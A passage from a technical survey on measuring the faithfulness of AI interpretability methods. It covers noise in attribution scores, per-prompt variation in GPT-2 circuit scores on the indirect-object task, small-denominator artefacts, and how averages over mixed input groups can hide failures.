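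Even the better guarantee is twice the actual loss. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) likewise notes that the original approach tends to overestimate risk. It also notes that a later method gets tighter limits by estimating the tail from the sample and adding a correction.

For most staged evaluations, it should be enough to fix the minimum acceptable score in advance and count the failures. 

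### Separating real spread from measurement noise

The first-stage formula for sample size already splits the variance of the scores into real variation and measurement noise, but it assumes that all inputs are equally noisy. If input $i$ would score $\theta_i$ with unlimited perturbations, and a single comparison on it has variance $\sigma_i^2$, then for a score that is the mean of $m$ independent comparisons, on average

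$$\operatorname{Var}(s_i) = \operatorname{Var}(\theta_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}.$$

The evaluator can estimate each $\sigma_i^2$ from the comparisons on input $i$, then subtract the last term from the observed variance to get the real variation.

The correction can be large. Suppose the evaluator reuses first-stage scores with five comparisons per input and finds a standard deviation of 0.20, a variance of 0.04. If a single comparison has an average variance of 0.16, the measurement noise term is 0.16/5 = 0.032, four fifths of the apparent variance. The remaining 0.008 is real variation, a standard deviation of about 0.09.

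Noise also creates false failures. Suppose an explanation's true score is 0.55, the minimum is 0.5, and each comparison is a pass or a fail. With 50 comparisons, the explanation has about a 20% chance of scoring below 0.5. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance is less than 0.1%.

The formula does not fit every metric. A deletion score with a fixed replacement value has no random perturbations, so the differences between its steps are not noise. Faithfulness correlation combines its comparisons with a correlation rather than a mean, so the evaluator has to compute the whole score several times and use the variance of the results. Some explanation methods, such as LIME, are also random. If users will see a single LIME explanation, the variation between runs affects the quality of what they see, and the evaluator should not subtract it. To isolate the metric's noise, the evaluator can keep the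 explanation fixed while repeating the metric.

### Rescoring the worst cases

Subtracting the noise corrects the variance but not the tail. If every explanation has a true score of 0.9, and the evaluator measures each of 1,000 inputs with 50 pass-or-fail comparisons, the lowest-scoring 5% will average only about 0.8. These inputs are no worse than the others and score lower only because of chance differences in their perturbations.

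The remedy is to rescore the worst inputs with fresh perturbations and exclude the old comparisons from the new score. In this example, the new average would be close to 0.9, and the apparent tail would vanish. If the explanations really were bad, the low scores would persist.

Rescoring is biased in the opposite direction. Some of the truly worst inputs may have had lucky perturbations and been missed by the first selection, so the rescored group can be better than the true worst 5%. On average, the original tail mean is at or below the true value for the sample and the rescored mean is at or above it, so the true value should lie between them, apart from chance error. If the two means are far apart, the evaluator needs more perturbations on every input. Rescoring the worst 10% and taking the lowest half also catches many of the missed inputs, though choosing the lowest half brings back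 a little of the first bias.

Rescoring 50 inputs with a thousand fresh perturbations each takes 50,000 model runs, compared with a million for measuring all 1,000 inputs as precisely. This reduction matters most when each perturbation requires a new explanation. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, report that testing stability (another word for robustness) takes a million evaluations for 100 images, with 50 perturbations per image and 200 steps to compute each explanation. A faithfulness test that keeps the explanation fixed would need only about 5,000 evaluations for the same images and perturbations, plus those needed to produce the 100 explanations.

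### New inputs for the second stage

Fresh perturbations do not remove the bias from the screen. A method may have passed partly because the sample happened to contain few of the inputs on which it fails. If so, measuring its tail on the same sample would again understate its failures.

Suppose a method scores either 0 or 1 on each input and has a true failure rate of 12%. The threshold is a mean of 0.90, and the evaluator screens on 100 inputs, so the method passes if it fails on ten or fewer. It passes about a third of the time. When it does, its failure rate on those 100 inputs averages 8.5%, but on new inputs from the same source it would average 12%.

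The evaluator should therefore set aside inputs for the second stage before running the first. Most inputs should go to the second stage, because estimating tails takes more data than estimating means. With 1,500 inputs, for example, the evaluator might use 300 for the first stage and 1,200 for the second. Related inputs, such as scans of the same person, should all go to the same stage.

Snell and colleagues offer an alternative for when there are too few inputs to divide. An evaluator can choose among several candidates on the same data and keep their guarantees valid by dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates, including those the screen discarded. With ten candidates, ruling out a 1% failure rate with no observed failures takes 528 inputs instead of 299. That may be worthwhile, since the same 528 inputs also serve for the screen. The correction is stricter than necessary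 when the methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It also applies only to the formal limits, so the observed failure rates and tail means would still look too good.

### Spread in published comparisons

*On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early case in which two methods had similar means but very different variances. The methods explain a prediction by listing the training examples that most influenced it. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test input would change if a training example counted slightly more, which requires approximating the inverse of a very large matrix. TracIn avoids the matrix by comparing gradients. It treats a training example as influential if a training step that lowers the example's loss would also lower the loss on the test input, and it adds up these comparisons over copies of the model saved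 during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that early copies may not represent the final model, so their version, TracIn++, uses three slightly altered copies of the final model. It also measures the influence of phrases rather than whole texts.

To measure faithfulness, they ranked the training examples for each test input and compared the ranking with a reference computed from the final model alone. The results below use a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

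| Method | Mean rank correlation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn++ | 60.14 | 3.57 |
| Influence function (IF++) | 59.37 | 20.50 |
| Control, using copies saved during training | 55.11 | 4.84 |

A screen with a threshold of 50 would keep all three methods. The means of TracIn++ and the influence function differ by less than one point, but their standard deviations are 1.9 and 4.5. If the scores were roughly normal, the worst 5% would average about 56 for TracIn++ and 50 for the influence function, a much larger gap than the one between the means.

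The comparison probably favours TracIn++, because the reference ranking is itself a version of TracIn++. It is also unclear whether the reported variance is across test inputs or across runs. Zhang and colleagues discuss it as stability across test inputs, but they also state that they ran the experiment five times. If the variance is across runs, it describes how repeatable the average is, and the second stage would need the scores for individual inputs.

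More recent papers publish those scores as distributions. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) include score distributions in an appendix but rank methods by their median scores. Ranking by medians would put method B above method A. They also adjusted their metrics' settings to get what they considered an appropriate distribution of scores. This is a reasonable way to avoid a metric on which every method scores the same, but it makes the spread depend partly on the tuning.

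Myana and colleagues plot the mean, interquartile range and full range of the scores for six attribution methods on six image classifiers. Their own method, ERIG, is a variant of integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They rank the methods by mean score on insertion, deletion and a related test. On one classifier, for example, ERIG has a mean insertion score of 0.489 and its closest rival, IDGI, has 0.492. The plots show that the interquartile ranges of ERIG and the strongest rival overlap heavily, so the ranking of the means is a poor guide to which method will score higher on a particular image. ERIG's interquartile range for stability does not overlap with that of any other method, but stability does not establish faithfulness.

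Myana and colleagues attribute the overlap in faithfulness scores to the metrics, which use only the order of the pixels. Differences in the classifier's starting confidence between images could also cause the overlap, since they widen all the ranges together.

Overlapping ranges therefore do not show that two methods are equally good. One method could score 0.01 higher than another on every image, and their ranges would still overlap almost completely. To detect this, or to find out whether two methods fail on the same images, the evaluator cannot rely on separate plots and has to subtract one method's score from the other's on each input and examine the differences. For methods A and B, the differences would show B ahead by about 0.1 on 900 inputs and behind by about 0.9 on the other 100.

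## Circuits that match the model on average but not on each prompt

When a circuit matches the model on average but differs greatly from it on many individual prompts, the circuit may not produce the behaviour, or the score may be a poor measure of performance on a single prompt. Researchers have defended both explanations, mostly for one circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2.

### The task and the circuit

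The task in the example about John and Mary is called indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to predict who receives something. The test prompts come from 15 sentence templates, filled with different names in two orders. If A is the right answer and B the other name, "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" has the order BABA. Starting it with "When Mary and John went to the store" gives ABBA. A model can solve both orders the same way, by finding the names, dropping the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left.

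In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task, which they had worked out by hand. It consists of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and the connections between them. To test it, they ablated the rest of the model and computed the logit difference recovered. If $q$ is the logit difference of the full model and $c$ that of the circuit, the score is

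$$r = \frac{c}{q} \times 100\%.$$

Unlike MIB's normalised score, $r$ does not subtract the logit difference of the empty circuit. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%.

### What happens on single prompts

Miller and colleagues first checked how much the 87% score depended on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole attention heads, except at the word positions where the circuit uses them. They had replaced the activations with averages over about seven altered prompts per template. Each choice affects the score. Ablating at every word position lowered it, as did taking replacement activations from a single altered prompt. Averaging over more altered prompts raised it.

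Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads also raised the score, to a median well over 100%. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections, so this test fits their claim most closely, yet the circuit overshoots the model on it. Miller and colleagues list seven earlier studies of this kind, and no two made all the same choices. The choices can matter in other models too. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in the text. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

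Miller and colleagues then kept the method the same and scored prompts individually. The interquartile range of the scores was as wide as 50 percentage points, which could mean, for example, that a quarter of the prompts scored below 60% and another quarter above 110%. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many examples, and asked researchers to evaluate circuits "in both the average case and worst case". Later work on single-prompt scores starts from this finding, including the main reply to Miller and colleagues. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary, harmless inputs.

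Miller and colleagues also argue that a circuit whose scores vary this much must be at least partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones. That can happen when a search algorithm maximises an average, but scores can also vary this much without any such tuning. Any circuit leaves out components. If those components push the model towards the right name on some prompts and away from it on others, the circuit will undershoot the model on the first and overshoot it on the second.

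They also found high variation in a second circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions in a small four-layer model. For this circuit they measured the probability of the correct answer. That measure involves no division, so the variation cannot come from a small denominator. But the full model's probability may also vary from prompt to prompt. If it is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, a perfectly faithful circuit would have the same two probabilities. Variation in the circuit's output is evidence against the circuit only where the model's output doesn't vary in the same way.

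### Two ways the average can mislead

The simpler problem is that errors on different prompts can cancel in the average. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 6.4 on one and 1.6 on the other. The circuit's scores are 160% and 40%, which average to 100%. But it is off by 2.4 logits on each prompt, which changes the odds between the two names by a factor of about 11.

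The other problem arises when $q$ differs between prompts. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.5, and the circuit has 4 and 1.5. The circuit's scores on the two prompts are 100% and 300%, which average 200%, but averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.75/2.25, or 122%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages from the same circuit when they divided for each prompt before averaging.

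The reason is that averaging first gives each prompt a weight proportional to its $q$:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i q_i} = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, r_i}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

In the example, the prompt with the score of 300% has only a ninth of the weight. It follows that

$$\bar{r} - \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i q_i} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q, r)}{\bar{q}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the ratios and $\bar{q}$ the average difference in the full model. When $\bar{q}$ is positive, the average of the ratios is higher only if high scores go with small values of $q$. The results of Miller and colleagues therefore already contain a clue to where the high scores come from, though a handful of extreme prompts would be enough to produce the gap.

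These problems matter most when researchers use the average to choose a circuit. *The Validation Gap*, the study of arithmetic, stops adding connections once mean faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. For each template, it averages the ratios from 1,000 pairs of prompts. If 999 pairs scored 80% and one scored 20,000%, the mean would be 99.9% and the search would stop. It would also stop if half the pairs scored 160% and half scored 40%.

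There is no sign that either of these things happened. For each model, the researchers also combined the final circuits for two kinds of arithmetic error. The combined circuits averaged between 97% and just over 100%, even though the search had not fitted them to the window, so the averages don't seem to have landed there by chance. The researchers also found that changing a few attention heads from the circuits changed how well the models detect errors, which is evidence for the circuits that doesn't depend on the score. But a stable average can still hide a wide spread across individual pairs, and checking for that requires each pair's score.

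The study keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. This should exclude most cases where $q$ is negative, but not those where it is barely above zero. It also narrows the claim, since one of the four models classified only about 60% of the pairs correctly.

### The case that extreme scores are harmless

Wu and colleagues, who study the variance of circuits, argue that the variation between prompts is largely benign. They measure the effect of a prompt as the change in the model's preference when the evaluator switches from the altered prompt to the original. If $q$ is now this effect in the full model and $c$ the effect in the circuit, they define unfaithfulness as

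$$U = \left|1 - \frac{c}{q}\right| = \frac{|q - c|}{|q|}.$$

Zero is best. The numerator, $|q - c|$, is the raw gap between circuit and model.

Wu and colleagues found that $U$ can be extreme even when each prompt has its own circuit. Finding one circuit by averaging over many prompts makes it suit some of them better than others, but this can't be the whole explanation for extreme values. Their main example is subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue a phrase such as "The books from the shops" with a plural verb. With circuits of about 826 connections in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one, sample 78, reached about 20.

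They then found that the prompts with extreme unfaithfulness scores tended to be those where the effect in the full model was near zero. The raw gap, by contrast, tended to grow with the size of the effect. They conclude that extreme scores usually result from dividing by a very small number rather than from a large difference between the circuit's output and the model's.

Sample 78's small denominator follows from the definitions and the sample's unfaithfulness score. The preference is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, which lies between −1 and 1, so the raw gap cannot exceed 2. At some circuit sizes the sample's unfaithfulness reaches about 80, so the full model's effect can be no larger than about 2/80, or 0.025. This does not prove that the raw gap is small. The argument for that relies on the trend across prompts.

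### Pessimistic unfaithfulness

Sample 78 also shows that unfaithfulness on a single prompt can be erratic. It is only 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections but climbs to about 80 for larger circuits, even though more connections should bring the circuit closer to the model. Wu and colleagues explain that a poor circuit can happen to give the model's output on one prompt, just as two very different curves can cross at a point. Adding connections may then improve the circuit over the whole task but move it away from the model on that prompt.

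To keep such coincidences from counting as success, they define pessimistic unfaithfulness as the highest unfaithfulness at the current circuit size or any larger one. For example, if unfaithfulness on a prompt is 0.3 with 100 connections, 2.0 with 500, 0.8 with 1,000 and 0.1 with 5,000, the pessimistic values are 2.0, 2.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The value at 100 connections rises from 0.3 to 2.0 because the circuit with 500 connections is much less faithful.

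This is useful for following one prompt as the circuit grows. It's less suitable for estimating a failure rate, because it counts a failure at 500 connections against a circuit with only 100. Researchers also test only some sizes, so they can miss the true maximum.

### Selective contribution scaling

The raw gap tends to shrink along with the effect, but less than proportionally, so dividing the gap by the effect gives a larger number when the effect is small. To explain this, Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism called selective contribution scaling. When a prompt has a stronger effect on the output, the most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly more.

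Suppose the circuit keeps the important connections and leaves out the minor ones, and that their contributions add up. On a strong prompt, the important connections contribute 0.80 and the minor ones 0.10, for a total effect of 0.90. On a weak prompt, they contribute 0.10 and 0.08, for a total of 0.18. The raw gap is then 0.10 on the strong prompt and 0.08 on the weak one. Dividing each gap by the total effect gives an unfaithfulness of 0.11 on the strong prompt and 0.44 on the weak one, so the weak prompt's score is four times as bad even though its gap is smaller.

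Wu and colleagues check each step in this chain with rank correlations. On prompts with weaker effects, importance is spread over more connections, so a circuit of a given size holds a smaller share of the total, and circuits with a smaller share are less faithful.

The mechanism explains moderately bad scores better than extreme ones. If the contributions add up and all have the same sign, a circuit recovers between 0% and 100% of the effect, and $U$ cannot exceed 1. A value near 20 requires contributions that oppose each other or interact. For example, if the important connections contribute 0.10 and the minor ones −0.095, the full effect is 0.005, the circuit's is 0.10, and $U$ is 19. The raw gap is still below 0.1, which supports Wu and colleagues. But the model is nearly indifferent on this prompt because two groups of connections cancel each other, and the circuit leaves one group out,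 so it doesn't explain the indifference.

### How far the reply reaches

Wu and colleagues mainly try to explain extremely poor scores. A few extreme values cannot affect the interquartile range that Miller and colleagues report, so small denominators could produce that 50-point range only if they were common.

The meaning of such a range depends on $q$. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt, 50 points is 2 logits, or a factor of about 7 in the odds between the names. If the difference is 0.5, 50 points is a quarter of a logit, or a factor of about 1.3. A plot of $c$ against $q$ for the prompts that Miller and colleagues used would show which case is closer to the truth. The reply does not show this because Wu and colleagues tested circuits from their own algorithm, usually one for each prompt, rather than the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

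Their results on IOI are also less reassuring than on other tasks. In most of their tests of per-prompt circuits, average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2 once the circuits were large enough. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it remained above 0.2 even with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the total. A few weak prompts could be raising the average, or the circuits could be missing something on many prompts.

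If the raw gap grows with the effect, the largest absolute misses are on the prompts where the model's preference is strongest. Switching from ratios to raw gaps therefore changes which prompts are in the tail but does not remove it.

Using per-prompt circuits to rule out the influence of averaging also has a problem, which is that these circuits may be worse. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) tried a similar approach on IOI in GPT-2 small with 1,000 connections. The circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. These figures may not be strictly comparable, since the first is an average over prompts and the second is for the dataset as a whole. But Wu and Barez plausibly attribute the difference to noise in the importance scores from a single prompt, which averaging over prompts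 reduces. Some extreme faithfulness scores may therefore persist in per-prompt circuits because of the circuits' lower quality.

The evidence for the reply comes from two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and three tasks with rigid templates. The trends hold for most templates, but many of the correlations are not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues attribute this to templates on which every prompt soon reaches low unfaithfulness, leaving little variation to explain. In the third task, where the model has to complete a year with a later one, the raw gap rises with the effect and then falls, and they dropped the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects before computing that correlation. The gap therefore doesn't always grow with the effect, although this doesn't undermine the claim that weak prompts have small gaps.

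### Larger models and harder questions

Wu and Barez ran a small test outside these tasks, looking for circuits that explain how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers multiple-choice questions about marketing. They measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. For three randomly chosen questions, the normalised score often went above 1 or below 0 as the circuit grew. The table shows one circuit for each question. The raw gap and the denominator are calculated from rounded values, so the scores don't match them exactly.

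| Question | Full model | Full model, altered question | Circuit | Raw gap | Denominator | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.22 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 1.09 | 0.43 | −1.57 |

Question 1 fits the reply well. The gap is small, and the score of 2.15 looks terrible only because the denominator is small too. On question 2, the model does better on the altered question than on the original, which makes the denominator negative, so the circuit scores above 1 even though it does worse than the model.

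The circuit really does fail on question 3. The full model is almost certain of the right answer, while the circuit slightly favours the wrong ones. The raw gap of 1.09 is close to the maximum of 1.33, and the denominator is not especially small. An evaluator who dismissed every extreme ratio as an artefact would miss this failure. The failure is not surprising, because the circuit keeps only about 1.3% of the model's connections. Three questions are too few to tell how common such failures are.

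Small denominators also occur in larger models, and averaging over a group of prompts does not always remove them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much a circuit's faithfulness can vary when only the sample of test prompts changes. With 200 prompts for each version of a task, the median estimate was 5.6 percentage points. For one version, tested on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was about 122 points because the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model. Wu and colleagues recommend averaging before dividing, which works when weak prompts are mixed with strong ones but not when the effect is close to zero for the whole group.

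### How much single connections vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, study the individual connections that researchers use to build circuits. They measure a connection's causal effect on one prompt by replacing its value with the one from an altered prompt and recording the change in the output. Most methods estimate this effect from gradients because computing it exactly for every connection takes a very large number of model runs. Méloux and colleagues computed it exactly for GPT-2 small on IOI and on the task with years.

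The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. If a connection has a mean effect of 0.2, its standard deviation would be about 0.1, and with a roughly normal distribution, about one prompt in six would have an effect below 0.1. When effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, a common gradient method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the estimate adds noise to the existing variation across prompts.

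These exact effects are not divided by the model's effect on each prompt, so a small denominator cannot explain why they vary. But their variation doesn't show that circuits are unfaithful on single prompts. Suppose a connection always carries a tenth of the model's effect, and that effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean. The connection's effect would also have a standard deviation of half its mean, even if the circuit matched the model perfectly on every prompt. To tell the difference, an evaluator would have to compare each connection's effect with the model's total effect on the same prompt. Selective contribution scaling predicts that the important connections will take a larger share on strong prompts.

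The result gives a reason to doubt circuits found on a single dataset. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and checking how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest that two such circuits should share, on average, at least 80% of the connections that appear in either. This overlap measures whether the search finds the same circuit again, not whether that circuit matches the model on each prompt.

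### What to report

For each prompt, the evaluator should record the full model's logit difference, the circuit's, and, if the score uses it, the full model's on the altered prompt. These numbers are enough to compute the ratio, the raw gap and the denominator. Readers given only the ratios cannot distinguish question 1 from question 3.

Wu and Barez propose normalised deviation faithfulness, which is $1 - U$, with negative values set to 0. It prevents extreme values from dominating an average, and it treats overshooting and undershooting alike, so they cannot cancel. But this bounded score is not enough, because it gives questions 1 and 3 the same score, 0, although their raw gaps are 0.14 and 1.09.

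For the average over a dataset, the two usual methods have different weaknesses. Averaging the ratios lets weak prompts dominate. Averaging the differences first, as Wu and colleagues recommend, avoids this but still allows cancellation: with circuit differences of 6.4 and 1.6 against 4 and 4 in the model, it gives a perfect 100%. A possible addition is to sum the absolute gaps before dividing:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i |q_i - c_i|}{\sum_i |q_i|}.$$

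The best score is 0. The two prompts that cancelled give 4.8/8, or 60%, and the pair with model differences of 4 and 0.5 gives 1/4.5, or 22%. This score is not standard, so an evaluator who uses it should also report the usual average.

The evaluator also needs to set a rule for small denominators before looking at the scores. Suppose a raw gap of up to $g$ is harmless, and a ratio more than $\rho$ away from 1 counts as a failure. A prompt with a harmless gap can then still fail if $|q|$ is below $g/\rho$. If $g$ is half a logit and $\rho$ is 0.5, this cut-off is 1 logit. The evaluator can judge prompts below the cut-off by the raw gap alone and report how many there are. Deleting them would remove prompts on which the circuit might strongly prefer one name while the model is indifferent.

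Raw gaps also suit the statistics of the second stage because a gap measured in probabilities has a maximum. The evaluator can therefore put a finite limit on the average gap over the worst 5% of prompts, which is impossible for the ratio.

Finally, one can count disagreements, which requires no division. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks whether the circuit and the model have the same top choice among a set of candidate answers. It reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, which reveals when a circuit reproduces only the correct answers. However, agreement ignores the size of the gap between circuit and model. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 agrees with a model at 4, while one at −0.05 disagrees with a model at 0.05. The raw gaps are 3.9 and 0.1, so the more serious miss is the one counted as agreement.

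## Averages over mixed groups of inputs

An explanation can be right about one kind of input and wrong about another. If the test set contains both kinds, the mean falls between the two groups' scores, at a point that depends on how many inputs of each kind the evaluator included. The tail of the score distribution usually shows that some inputs do badly, but not whether those inputs have anything in common. Users need to know this because if an attribution method fails only on sarcastic film reviews, they can ignore it on those and rely on it elsewhere, but if it fails on a random 10% of reviews, they cannot tell which explanations to distrust.

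### How the mix determines the verdict

If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test set and has mean faithfulness $\mu_g$, the overall mean is

$$\mu = \sum_g w_g\,\mu_g.$$

Suppose method P averages 0.95 on sincere reviews and 0.45 on sarcastic ones, and the screening threshold is 0.80.

| Share of sarcastic reviews | Mean faithfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | Passes |
| 30% | 0.80 | Just passes |
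| 50% | 0.70 | Fails |

The model, the method and its explanations are the same in every row.

The mix can also change which method looks better, as it did when Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records. If method Q averages 0.80 on sincere reviews and 0.75 on sarcastic ones, P has the higher mean only when less than a third of the reviews are sarcastic. Comparisons between papers are even riskier because their test sets differ. Suppose method R averages 0.90 on sincere reviews and 0.40 on sarcastic ones, which is worse than P on both. If one paper tests R on a set with 10% sarcastic reviews and another tests P on a set with 50%, R's published mean will be 0.85 and P's will be 0.70.

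A high mean rules out a bad group only if the group is large. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$\mu_g \geq 1 - \frac{1-\mu}{w_g}.$$

With a mean of 0.95, a group that makes up half the test set must average at least 0.90, but a group that makes up 5% of it could score 0 on every input.

For circuits, averaging the logit differences before dividing gives more weight to prompts on which the model's logit difference is large. A group with a large gap between the full model and the empty circuit therefore counts for more than its share of the prompts.

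### Two name orders

The informal forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a case from the IOI task. The author and a collaborator studied a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of many simpler signals. Interventions on the feature, averaged over all the IOI prompts, suggested it was important for the task. But when they looked at where the feature was active, they found it was involved only in the BABA prompts, where John comes before Mary, and not in the ABBA prompts.

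The post also describes experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. On questions about gun rights, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly as the steering got stronger. But on a significant fraction of individual questions, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer.

These are one researcher's observations, not a controlled study. In the comments, the author guesses that the circuit containing the IOI feature is sound overall, but has not tested this rigorously. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* has figures for the same two name orders in GPT-2 small. The circuits below contain 5% of the model's connections, chosen by ablating each connection in turn.

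| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA | Faithfulness on both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Both orders pooled | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The circuit found on the pooled prompts recovers 94% of the model's preference on the pooled test set, which would satisfy most evaluators, but only 57% on ABBA prompts. The unweighted average of its ABBA and BABA scores is 76%. In every row, the pooled score is almost the same as the BABA score, so the ABBA prompts must have very little weight. Either the pooled set contains few ABBA prompts, or the gap between the full model and the empty circuit is much smaller on them.

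The circuit found on BABA prompts scores 0.93 on ABBA prompts, so one circuit of this size can serve both orders. The low score of 0.57 is therefore a fault of the circuit found on the pooled prompts, and is not evidence that GPT-2 handles the two orders by different mechanisms. This comparison depends on the search algorithm. With a faster, gradient-based search, the BABA circuit scored 0.85 on BABA prompts but only 0.55 on ABBA prompts, and even the circuit found on ABBA prompts scored only 0.59 on ABBA prompts.

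### Templates that use different circuits

Wu and colleagues trace many extreme scores on single prompts to small denominators, but they are much less reassuring about differences between templates. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts built from various templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either.

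For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Noise in the circuits found on single prompts cannot explain this pattern, because it would also lower the overlap within groups.

A circuit found on one prompt template can reverse the model's preference when applied to another. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", which might continue "likes". They measured the probability of verbs in the expected form minus the probability of verbs in the other form. On the teachers prompt, this difference was 0.12 for the full model, 0.07 for the prompt's own circuit and −0.22 for the senators circuit. Applying the teachers circuit to the senators prompt did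 less damage, giving 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model. The overlap between the two circuits was about 0.13.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways and no test set covers them all. They also tested models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping these would use the same circuit for every template. Sparse training didn't increase the overlap between templates on a task of closing quotation marks in code, where the average overlap was 0.31 for one such model and 0.37 for an ordinary model with a similar test loss.

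Their conclusion partly depends on what counts as one task. The verb has to agree with the first noun in the senators prompt and with the last noun in the teachers prompt, so a model might reasonably handle them differently. Their conclusion still counts against a circuit presented as the explanation of subject-verb agreement in general, but it gives less reason to doubt that good circuits can be found for narrower tasks.

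### Transfer between variants of a task

Two quite different circuits can both reproduce the model's output, so low overlap does not prove that a circuit fails on another template. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests for failure directly, on 32 variants of four tasks and up to three models per task. In one task, entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a given box contains. The variants of this task change the length of the list, the position of the queried item or the wording.

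The researchers found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from related ones. Let $C_i$ be the circuit found on variant $i$, and $f(C_i, D_j)$ its faithfulness on the test prompts of variant $j$. The shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

which compares the borrowed circuit with variant $j$'s own circuit on the same prompts.

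Some shortfall could arise by chance, so the study estimated a noise floor for each variant. The researchers resampled the 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, and recorded how much the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit differed between the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. A transfer counted as a failure only if its shortfall exceeded the floors of both variants. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6, so a four-point gap between two groups of 200 prompts would often be within the noise.

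Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit found on questions about the first item of an eight-item list scored 0.27 on questions about the last item, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those last-item questions.

The 136 pairs give 272 transfers, of which 100 failed. If the choice of test prompts were the only source of error, about seven transfers would exceed the floor by chance, so test sampling probably does not explain most of the failures. However, the floor does not account for the choice of the 600 prompts used to find each circuit. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, so the choice of these prompts may explain some of the smaller failures.

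The rule also has no penalty for overshooting. On the same model, a circuit found on eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists, while the circuit found on two-item lists scored 1.11. The shortfall is negative, so this counts as a successful transfer, even though the eight-item circuit's score is almost twice the full model's. An evaluator who wants the circuit to match the model should compare the scores' distances from 1, which are 0.98 and 0.11.

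Circuit overlap was a poor guide to transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Evaluators should therefore measure faithfulness on each variant rather than infer it from overlap.

A circuit can score well on every group of inputs even if it combines separate mechanisms. In another experiment, the researchers searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of addition problems and entity binding. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of these single-task circuits. Scoring the mixed circuit separately on each task would not reveal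 a problem, because it does reproduce the model's behaviour on both, but it would be wrong to describe it as one algorithm.

### Right and wrong predictions

For attributions, an obvious way to split the inputs is by whether the model's prediction is correct. Developers often use explanations to investigate mistakes, and a method that is less faithful on wrong predictions would be less useful for this.

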